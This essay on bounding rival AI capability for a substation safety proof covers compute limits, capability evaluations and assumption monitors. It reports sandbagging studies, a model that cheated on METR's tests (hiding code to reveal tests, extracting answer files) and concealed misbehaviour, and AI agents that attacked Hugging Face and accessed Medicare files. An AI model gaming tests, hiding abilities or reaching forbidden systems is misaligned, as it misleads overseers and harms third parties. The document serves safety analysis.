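The substation's engineers would want to act long before a successful attack became certain. The best known general attack on their 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, and its chance of success grows with the square of the work done. If the engineers can tolerate a one-in-a-million chance each year, the break point is about 2¹¹⁸ operations a year. That is about 250,000 times what a rival with every AI chip in the world could perform. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, this margin would last between 13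 and 14 years.

In practice, testing a guess takes many operations, and AI chips are designed to multiply large tables of numbers, not to test keys. At 1,000 operations per guess, an 80-bit key would last almost five days instead of seven minutes. Treating each operation as a guess therefore overestimates the rival, which is safer than underestimating it.

An inventory of AI chips misses other kinds of hardware. In 2025, the specialised machines that mine Bitcoin performed about 10²¹ hash computations a second, or nearly 2⁹⁵ a year, each roughly comparable to testing a guess. Those machines can't attack signatures, but a rival could build others that can. The engineers have almost 18 doublings to spare, so they can allow for this by adding several to their estimate. But data on computing power can't protect them against a better method of attack, as the SIKE case showed.

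### Converting operations into skill

There is no similar conversion from computing power to skill. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but people did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. This may be because xAI lacked some of its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

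Those improvements also weaken any fixed limit on training compute. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a limit of *L* operations allows a rival to train a model that would originally have needed

*L* × *g*ᵗ operations.

Estimates of *g* differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) found that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to predict the next word with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which makes *g* roughly 3. This estimate covers improvements in basic training but not whether models became better at useful tasks. In 2025, Ho and other researchers combined many tests into a single scale of capability and found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold a year.

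Aaron Scher, also in 2025, estimated how quickly followers catch up. He looked for the least compute anyone later used to match levels that the best models had already reached. That amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the method. Not all of the gain comes from algorithms, because followers can also use better training data and learn from stronger models' answers.

The table shows what happens to a limit of 10²⁵ operations. It also considers a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, around the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, the site would need two years to perform as many operations as xAI used for Grok 4. The last column shows how long it would need, after one year of progress, to train an equally capable model.

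| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the limit is worth after a year | How long a tenfold margin lasts | Time for the hidden site to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 25 months | 8 months |
| 6 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 15 months | 4 months |
| 16 times | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 10 months | 7 weeks |
| 60 times | 6 × 10²⁶ | 7 months | 12 days |

After two years, the limit would allow the equivalent of nine times as much computing power at the lowest rate and 3,600 times as much at the highest. An engineer who doesn't know which rate is right is therefore uncertain by a factor of 400 about what the limit allows, even if everyone obeys it and every measurement is exact.

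Scher's range is the most relevant to a safety proof because a rival can exceed a bound on skill just by catching up with someone else. The drift may be slower for a rival restricted to small training runs, because some of the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues discuss suggests that many improvements help mainly in large ones.

Regulators could try to keep the limit meaningful by lowering it every year, but they would then have to find ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests that inspection fails first at small sites. Suppose a 10 MW site is the smallest that matters this year. At the lowest rate of improvement, a site of about 3 MW could do the same work next year. At the highest rate, 170 kW would be enough, little more than one modern rack of AI servers uses.

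### Computation at the time of use

Limits on training compute also don't cover the computation a rival uses to run the finished model. A limit on all of a rival's chips would cover both training and use, but the same chips can do more each year.

The price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI's research summary. Suppose a rival can afford ten independent attempts on the substation this year. If it has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of the attack's ten steps, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 1 per cent. If the price falls ninefold, the same money buys 90 attempts next year and the chance rises to 8 per cent. If the price falls 900-fold, the rival can make 9,000 attempts with the same skill and budget, and will almost certainly succeed.

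Counting operations may also be the wrong way to measure capacity for running AI agents, because agents depend heavily on how quickly chips can move data through memory and between one another. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. If both rates continued, a forecast of the number of attempts based on the second figure would be too low by a factor of almost two after one year and more than three after two.

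### The substation's three assumptions

Data on computing power give good support to the assumption that no rival can forge a signature by brute force. Engineers can state in the proof that the assumption fails at 2¹¹⁸ operations a year, and each year compare that figure with the total capacity of the world's chips. They don't need the inspections or chip meters that other uses of compute limits would require.

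The data help with only one part of the assumption about skill, the number of attempts. If the engineers know how much computation one attempt takes, they can use the number of chips to calculate the most attempts rivals could make in a year. They would have to measure that amount of computation again whenever a better model or a more efficient way of running one appeared. They would also have to test the rivals' abilities to estimate how likely each attempt is to succeed.

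The data provide no evidence for the assumption about access. Epoch AI can detect a new row of cooling units in Memphis, but not a laptop that a technician has plugged into the substation's maintenance socket.

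## Can a bound be tied to the results of capability tests?

The substation's engineers can use data on chips to bound how many attempts rivals make on it, but they also need to know how likely each attempt is to succeed. The obvious way to find out is to let AI systems try. Governments, AI companies and nonprofits already run many such tests, and an engineer might hope to use a published score in the proof as a bound on skill.

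However, a test result gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, and the proof requires an upper limit. A model that breaks into a practice network once has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have had poor instructions, too little time or a broken tool.

### What a run of failures shows

The engineers could build a replica of the controller and let the best available model attack it. This would test the attack directly, so they would not have to convert a general hacking score into a set of attacks. If the model fails in all of *n* independent attempts, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is at most about 3/*n*. After 300 failures, for example, the limit is about 1 per cent.

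That is too high if rivals can retry. If they can make 1,000 attempts a year and the town will accept a 1 per cent yearly chance that any attempt succeeds, the success rate per attempt has to be below about one in 100,000. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 300,000 attempts without a success.

Testing each of the attack's ten steps separately takes 150 attempts instead of 300,000. The engineers can start the model at each step in turn, as if it had completed the earlier ones. If it fails all 15 attempts at every step, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below 30 per cent at all ten. Its chance of completing the whole attack would then be below 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But this assumes that a model gains no advantage from having done the earlier steps itself, and that a rival can't find a shorter route.

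Both calculations cover only the model the engineers tested, with the tools and instructions they gave it. The tests estimate the model's success rate for the setups (tools and instructions) the engineers tried, but the proof requires the highest success rate over every setup a rival could devise.

### Bringing out everything a model can do

Evaluators try to close this gap through elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks. They choose the software that gives the model its tools and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run the main set, with six attempts at each task, and check whether the model cheated or used up its token allowance. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

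Attackers have longer than that, because they can keep improving the tools around a model for as long as they use it. The engineers can add a margin to allow for this. If better tools typically doubled a model's task horizon in the year after its release, the engineers could double the test result before using it. Past gains are only a rough guide, though, because someone may find a much better setup at any time.

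Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why this problem is worse for AI than for older technology. AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, whereas aircraft engineers specify what a component should do before building it. Suppliers may also update a model without notice. Their concern is with organisations that rely on such a model, but the substation's engineers are in a weaker position because they aren't even customers for most of the rival systems whose capabilities they have to bound.

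### Models that hold back

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide certain skills, then compared ways of recovering them. Clever prompts worked on some models, but further training was more reliable. Later that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare a group of models, some of which deliberately underperformed. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Training brought out the hidden skills, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

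For a capability bound, this kind of false alarm does little harm. The engineers want to know the most a model can do, and its score after training is closer to that whether or not it was underperforming before. A bigger problem is that outsiders usually can't retrain a closed model without its developer's help. Also, the models in these experiments underperformed because people had trained them to, and a model that learned to underperform by itself might be harder to detect.

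METR (2026) raised a related worry after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model reasoned a good deal about the test environment and had fairly obvious faults, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such faults. But if a later model showed far fewer of them, METR might become more concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

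The owner of a rival system can also hide what the system can do, for example by submitting an older version for testing. None of the methods for detecting a dishonest model would reveal this.

### Three answers for one model

Even when a model performs as well as it can, its score can depend heavily on how evaluators count cheating. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

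METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a task horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about 20 months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

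The cheating matters more for the substation than it would in a test of programming, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the surrounding software is what a rival would do to the controller. But the flaws in METR's tests may have been much easier to exploit than those in a controller, so the 270-hour figure is not a good measure of hacking skill either.

METR's estimates for other recent models are also very uncertain.

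| Model | Estimated task horizon | Interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 75 to 350 minutes | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 877 |

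The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* why the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide. METR estimates a model's ability by placing it between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. The upper end of the interval, which a safety proof needs most, therefore becomes uncertain first.

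When few hard tasks remain, small decisions in the analysis also matter more. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its statistical model. The correction cut the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20 per cent but changed those of older ones less. METR now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

An engineer who took Mythos Preview's horizon to be 16 hours when it was really 55 would overstate the margin by a factor of 3.4. A margin the engineer believed was tenfold would be only 2.9-fold. If attackers' better tools then doubled the horizon, the margin would fall to about 1.5-fold. At METR's doubling time, that margin would last 71 days, instead of the 435 days expected from a tenfold margin.

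### Skill at which tasks?

METR released a new version of its tests in November 2026, with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Harder tasks should help restore the upper limit, because models fail some of them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, says the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

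The same models did poorly when the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The attack on the substation probably doesn't require the same kind of judgement, because an attacker can quickly see whether an exploit works. If so, an engineer can put little weight on this result.

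Test results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, in the company's own research, AI agents working alone succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Their success rate at tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. Naam calculates that, at 80 per cent success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work.

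The engineers should use the higher figure unless they can show that the attack resembles the tasks at which models do badly. The lower figure may be the better guide to most office work, but an attacker can choose a target and a method that suit the model, whereas staff at OpenAI have to do whatever the research requires.

### An attack in 32 steps

A bound can also fail abruptly if it depends only on whether rivals can complete a task. In a practice network built by AISI, a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and a later version finished in six of ten. Mythos Preview would have voided any guarantee that assumed no rival could complete the attack.

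This is partly because the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If every step is equally hard, the steps are independent, and a run ends at the first failure, a model with success rate *p* per step completes the 32-step attack with probability *p*³².

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 96.3% | 18.2 | 30% |
| 98.4% | 24.8 | 60% |

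A model that rarely finishes therefore needs only a modest improvement at each step to finish most of the time.

The assumption that each step succeeds or fails independently is only an illustration, and it doesn't fit the results for Opus 4.6 well. If it held, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95.3 per cent per step, and the model would have completed the whole attack about 22 per cent of the time. More likely, a few hard steps stopped most of its runs. In that case, a bound can fail even more abruptly, because a model that learns the one skill it lacks may go from never finishing the attack to finishing it often.

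The two versions of Mythos Preview had only ten attempts each, so the difference between their results could be partly luck. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent. But both versions had the same name, so engineers who retest only when a new name appears would have missed any real improvement.

Recording how far each model gets and where it stops would give more warning. In the table, a model with a 90 per cent success rate per step almost never completes the attack, but with a slightly higher rate it often would.

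### Google DeepMind's inability case

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used test results to set an upper limit on what a model can do. They published this as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Their safety case covers the company's own model, but the substation's engineers need the same kind of argument about rival systems.

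The argument is that a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm in this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The evidence for the second claim came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument as if a company were using it to decide whether to deploy the model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way. They praised it for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not shown that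 the model wasn't sandbagging, or made clear whether the claim covered only the language model or also any tools and memory that people might add to it.

The review also challenges the first part of DeepMind's argument, that humans under normal oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. Barrett and colleagues point to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code, and to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 2024. These accidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage, though not that someone could have planned such harm without getting caught. The substation's engineers could also overestimate how much skill it takes to cause severe harm. If they test whether rivals can complete a ten-step attack, but there is a way to trip the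 breakers in one step, an accurate measurement of skill won't help them.

Barrett and colleagues also ask how long such a case remains valid. Developers want their products to understand their situation, so a company that relies on its model's lack of situational awareness is also working to give it that awareness. The reviewers recommend stating in the case what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Engineers who bound a rival's skill could do the same, for example by stating that they will withdraw the bound as soon as any model completes seven of the ten steps on the replica.

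METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used similar conditions. METR had earlier judged that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks. It then checked whether the new model was a small improvement, and found no important changes in its design, its training incentives or what it could act on. An engineer could extend an old test result to a new model in this way if the developer disclosed enough to check the conditions.

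### How often to test again

To allow for progress between tests, DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability level it considers critical. Barrett and colleagues explain that if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

The assumption holds only if the gap is large enough for the time between tests. If the critical level is *L*, the time between tests is Δ and capability doubles every *d* days, the alert threshold can be at most

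*L* / 2^(Δ/*d*).

The table gives this as a share of the critical level, for two of METR's doubling times.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 62% | 49% |
| 6 months | 38% | 24% |
| 12 months | 14% | 6% |

If models improve at the faster rate, a company that tests every six months therefore has to act when a model is only a quarter of the way to the critical level. These figures exclude measurement error, which for the models above could be several times as large as the whole gap.

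Published rules differ on how often developers should test their models or report on them. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as for models that haven't changed. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Under its original 2024 framework, DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective training compute and every three months of further training. The September 2025 version allows the company to test more often or change its alert thresholds if faster progress makes the safety buffer too small. OpenAI's April 2025 framework links testing to events, such as the release of a much more capable model, and sets no regular schedule.

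Testing after an event, such as a model release, works better when progress comes in jumps, since a fixed schedule might leave a new model untested for months. Scheduled tests are better when many small changes add up but none seems important enough to trigger a test. The substation's engineers need both, and they have to follow every major developer, because the guarantee fails as soon as any rival reaches the break point.

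Outside review takes up part of the time between tests. The review by Barrett and colleagues took six people about one day a week for three months. If tests are due every six months, such a review lasts for half the interval, and in that time the best rival's horizon grows by about 60 per cent at METR's 131-day doubling time.

### Rivals that outsiders can't test

The strongest rivals may be models that no outsider can use. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has three internal models that score higher than any the public has seen. METR publishes a model's task horizon only once the model is public, and it doesn't cover every release. After an update in May 2026, its list still had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. The highest published score is therefore only a lower limit on what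 rivals can do, because the tested model may be able to do more than its score shows and an untested model may be better.

Some evaluators do get inside access, but only at each company's discretion. For its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR received scores for unreleased models, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that six METR staff are to have "employee-like" access to Anthropic's premises and researchers. In the assessment, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, but not what the evidence was. OpenAI's legal team had to give approval before METR could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but also tells readers not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

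Setting a bound takes less information than these assessments contain. A company could let an outside evaluator confirm each month that none of its internal models had passed a stated level on a hacking test. Competitors would learn roughly how good its models were, but not how it had trained them. The engineers could then set the bound at that level, plus a margin for abilities the test failed to elicit and for improvement before the next confirmation. The arrangement would cover only companies that took part, not a secret government project or a thief with stolen weights.

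### Attackers with open weights

Some attackers can use only models whose weights are public, perhaps because they can't get accounts with the leading companies or don't want those companies to see what they are doing. Engineers can test these models far more thoroughly than closed ones, because they can download the weights, remove the safeguards, retrain the model on the replica controller and run it as often as their budget allows.

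The engineers can also estimate what such attackers will have next, because open models follow closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag at about four months, and AISI puts it at four to seven months on hacking tasks. If the lag holds, the engineers will have about four months between the first time a closed model completes the attack on the replica and the time an open model can do the same. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated for hacking, task length grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 over a lag of four to seven months, and the engineers can add this factor to their margin against these attackers.

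This bound is usable but short-lived, and it can fail early. The lag is an average, so some open models arrive sooner, and a cautious engineer would use the shortest lag on record for similar tasks. A company could publish the weights of a leading model, or someone could steal them, and the lag would disappear in a day. The bound also doesn't cover attackers who get access to a closed model under a false name. If developers of open models train them to do well on popular tests, the models' real skills may lag further behind than their scores suggest, but the bound would then err on the safe side by overestimating them.

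Mythos Preview first completed the 32-step attack in April 2026. If AISI's range for the lag applies to this test, open models would have matched it between August and November. An engineer who relies on the lag should therefore assume, from the end of November at the latest, that anyone with enough hardware to run such a model can complete the attack in about three of ten attempts.

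## How can the assumptions be monitored, and what should happen when one fails?

When Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack, an operator who had assumed that no rival could do so needed to find out quickly and know how to respond. An assumption monitor checks during operation whether an assumption behind a guarantee still holds. If the assumption fails, the operator can no longer rely on the guarantee, and the system enters a more restricted mode called its fallback.

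To build a monitor, engineers first use the world model to work out what they should observe if the bound holds. In the substation, if no rival can forge a signature or reach the signing key, every valid command that arrives at the controller also appears in the control room's own log. Engineers then write software that continually compares the commands the controller receives with that log. Finally, they decide what should happen if the two don't match. In this case, the controller could stop obeying network commands, and staff at the site would operate the breakers by hand.

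Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checks of this kind and suggest disabling an AI system when there are signs that its world model is wrong. They add that switching a system off can be dangerous, for example when it is controlling a moving car, so the designers also need a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

### Deriving the check from the proof

It can be hard to decide what a monitor should check. It needs to catch failures that void the proof without stopping the system over differences that don't affect safety. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that derives the check from the same formal model as the safety proof. The software works out the condition that two successive readings must satisfy if the model can explain the change between them. It also proves that the safety result applies to the real system while the readings satisfy that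 condition.

Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller reads the water level *x* at least every ε seconds and then chooses a flow *f*, which is negative when the tank is draining. It can drain at most 1 litre a second, and it may fill at no more than (*m* − *x*)/ε, where *m* is the level of a full tank, so the tank can't overflow before the next reading.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 95, and the controller takes a reading every ten seconds. The largest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres a second. One part of the monitor checks the controller, so if the unverified control software commands an inflow of 0.8 litres a second, the monitor blocks it. The other part compares the measured water level with the level the model predicts. At an inflow of 0.4 litres a second, the level should be 99 litres ten seconds later. A reading of 99.5 means that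 water is coming from somewhere the model leaves out. The tank hasn't overflowed, but the proof no longer applies, so the monitor starts the fallback, which drains the tank.

Whether the fallback works depends on how wrong the model is. The stray inflow here is 0.05 litres a second, which the drain can easily handle, but 2 litres a second would have flooded the room before the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer claim a provably safe fallback only if there is a limit on how far reality can depart from the model, and they say guarantees are impossible without one. If the engineers know that the stray inflow never exceeds 0.2 litres a second, they can leave room for two extra litres between readings. They still need a bound on how far the world can stray before the next check, but it can be a looser one.

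Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives an example of a monitor that exposes a false assumption in a verified model. The model describes a bouncing ball, and the proof shows that the ball never rises above the height from which it fell. To keep the formulas short, Platzer assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The monitor derived from this model therefore requires the ball to leave the ground as fast as it arrived, so every real ball violates it on the first bounce.

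If a ball moves slower than the proof assumes, the violation is harmless, because a slower ball doesn't rise as high. An alarm therefore means that the proof doesn't apply, but harm may not be close. Sometimes the right response is to prove the property again from a weaker assumption.

Inexact sensors limit what a monitor can detect. If the tank's gauge is accurate only to within a litre, a reading of 99.5 is consistent with a true level of 99, so the engineers can't treat it as a mismatch. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors measure only part of their state.

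### Keeping the fallback within reach

A fallback is useless if the system switches to it too late. The simplex architecture, from the 1990s, addresses this problem. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance controller that may not be fully verified, a backup controller, and a monitor that watches for approaching danger. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

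The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. A moving aircraft takes time to change course, so waiting until the next state would be unsafe is too late. In the original design, engineers prove in advance that the backup is safe, which can be very difficult.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. The main controller proposes a command. The backup controller then proposes a whole plan that begins with that command and ends in something the system can safely do forever, such as staying parked at the side of the road. A third component, the decision module, checks the plan against every disturbance the model allows. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out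 the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan, and at each step it either keeps its plan or replaces it with another safe one, so it always has a safe plan. Neither controller has to be correct. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the main controller keeps full control if it proposes only recoverable commands and the other components find and accept every safe plan. In one case study, neural networks flying F-16s caused a collision, but with the checks in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

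The substation has no such recovery period. A breaker can open within a fraction of a second of a command, so a forged command does its damage before anyone can compare the logs. The engineers could make the controller hold each remote command for 30 seconds while it checks with the control room, over a separate line, that the command is in the log. Automatic protection against short circuits can't wait 30 seconds, so it would have to work locally, without any network command.

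### Fallbacks that depend on the same bound

Mehmood and colleagues prove safety for every disturbance in a set *W*, and their decision module checks backup plans against the same set. They also assume that the model of the system is accurate. If a rival can cause disturbances outside *W*, the backup plan may be as unsafe as the command it replaces.

The car from the earlier example has the same weakness. Its fallback is to brake, which is sure to work from 80 metres behind only if the car in front brakes at a rate below the break point. If that car suddenly brakes at 12 m/s², a monitor can detect it, but too late for braking to prevent a collision. The warning has to come earlier, for example from news that cars with better brakes have gone on sale. The driver could then switch to the longer gap, which is safe however hard the car in front brakes.

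Dalrymple and colleagues account for this in their driving example. The backup has to meet fewer safety requirements and has its own world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. There can be several levels of backup. A car might first drop the goal of reaching its destination, then the goal of staying in its lane, and keep only the goal of stopping without hitting anyone.

One improvement in AI could defeat both the substation's original guarantee and its fallback if staff receive their instructions by telephone. Staff who work the breakers by hand don't rely on digital signatures, but a rival that can imitate the supervisor's voice could tell them what to do. The engineers should list the assumptions behind the guarantee and the fallback and look for any they share. To guard against imitated calls, staff could ring the control room back on a fixed line before they touch anything.

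### Signposts

Monitors inside the controller can detect a rival only after it has touched the controller. To find out earlier that a bound is failing, engineers need signals from the outside world. The research organisation RAND developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) tells planners to list a plan's assumptions and identify those that could fail within the planning period. For each of these, planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in the assumption's vulnerability. They also plan shaping actions, which affect whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the assumption's failure.

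Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain that morning is a signpost, phoning ahead to reserve a table is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow a car if yours breaks down is a hedging action. Dewar thinks the most dangerous assumptions are often unwritten, and that people who didn't make the plan are good at finding them. For example, a visiting electrician might ask the substation's engineers about the old modem that none of them remembered.

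For the substation, the list could look like this.

| Assumption | Signal inside the system | Signal from the world | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival can forge a signature | A valid command that is missing from the control room's log | A new attack on elliptic-curve keys | Work the breakers by hand until a new signature scheme is in place |
| Rivals can reach only the network port | An unfamiliar device on the control room's network, or a broken seal on the cabinet | Reports of AI agents getting out of closed environments | Disconnect outside links and inspect |
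| No rival completes the chain of attack | Messages that match the first steps of the attack | A new model's release or test score | Shut down the data service |

The last column matters because a signal is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it implies. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes this point about self-driving cars. If visibility gets worse, the car has to both detect the change and work out how it affects safe operation.

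Separate responses also let the operator avoid shutting down everything at once. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) proposes giving each component a contract that states what it assumes and guarantees, and having software check the contracts during operation. If only the skill assumption fails, the substation can close its data service and keep remote control of the breakers. The factory's energy agent would lose its load data, but the town would still have electricity.

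### Problems that should fall first

Engineers can get earlier warning from easier problems that resemble the protected one. The best known general attack on a 200-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2¹⁰⁰ operations. The substation's break point is 2¹¹⁸ operations a year, 18 doublings higher. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a rival that can break a 200-bit key in a year will need another 13 to 14 years to reach the break point. The first published break of such a key would therefore be a good signpost for growth in computing power.

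Small challenge keys would give poor warning of new methods of attack. The program that broke a full-size SIKE key in about an hour needed only minutes for two smaller challenge keys, so anyone waiting for the small keys to be broken had almost no time to react.

The engineers can also build easier versions of the attack on their replica controller. If all steps are equally hard and independent, a model that completes a five-step version once in 100 attempts would complete the full ten-step attack once in 10,000, which leaves some time to respond. If the engineers wait until a model completes the five-step version half the time, it would already complete the full attack one time in four.

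Dewar and colleagues say that the main difficulty with signposts is ensuring that they are unambiguous and that nobody has planted them to mislead. Both conditions are hard to meet with AI. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's task horizon fell on both sides of 100 hours, so a signpost at that level would have been ambiguous. Developers can also hide a real change by delaying a release. A rival that can set off the alarm can force the substation into manual operation at the worst moment, such as during a storm. The staff must therefore be able to run the fallback safely for days, even when they suspect that the alarm is false.

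### How long does a false guarantee stay in use?

Suppose a bound fails λ times a year on average, engineers check it every *T* years, and the result takes a further *D* years to reach someone who can act on it. A failure can happen at any point between two checks, so the next check comes *T*/2 later on average. The operator therefore relies on a false guarantee for roughly

λ(*T*/2 + *D*)

of the time, if the result is small. If the bound fails once in four years and engineers check it every six months, that is about 6 per cent. A reporting delay of two months raises it to about 10 per cent.

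| Time between checks | Reporting delay | Share of time the guarantee is relied on while false |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6.3% |
| 6 months | 2 months | 10.4% |
| 1 month | 2 months | 5.2% |
| 1 day | 2 months | 4.2% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 0.1% |

If the delay stays at two months, checking daily instead of monthly improves the result by only one percentage point. An operator facing that delay should spend money on getting the news sooner.

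The share also estimates δ, the probability that some rival is outside the bound at a randomly chosen moment. The true risk of harm is probably lower, since a rival may never use its new ability, but the proof doesn't show how much lower.

When failures are frequent or delays are long, the operator needs the more exact formula

(*T*/2 + *D*) / (1/λ + *T*/2 + *D*),

which divides the average time a failure lasts by the average length of a full cycle, from one restored guarantee to the next.

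Both formulas assume that every check finds a failure if there is one. If each check has only a probability *q* of finding a failure, the average delay grows from *T*/2 + *D* to *T*(1/*q* − 1/2) + *D*. With half-yearly checks that each have a 50 per cent chance of finding a failure, and a two-month reporting delay, the operator relies on a false guarantee for an average of 11 months after each failure, or about 19 per cent of the time.

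Making the checks more sensitive reduces missed failures but usually causes more false alarms. If a monthly check gives a false alarm 2 per cent of the time, the substation will have about one false alarm every four years, as many as it has real failures, so about half of its switches to manual operation will be unnecessary. That may be acceptable, but a 20 per cent rate would produce almost ten false alarms for each real failure, and staff would probably start to ignore the alarms.

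### Two delays in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how long the delay can be. In both, an assumption about access failed because AI agents reached systems that were supposed to be inaccessible to them.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. The other incident took longer to discover. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and the government heard about it on 10 September, after 84 days.

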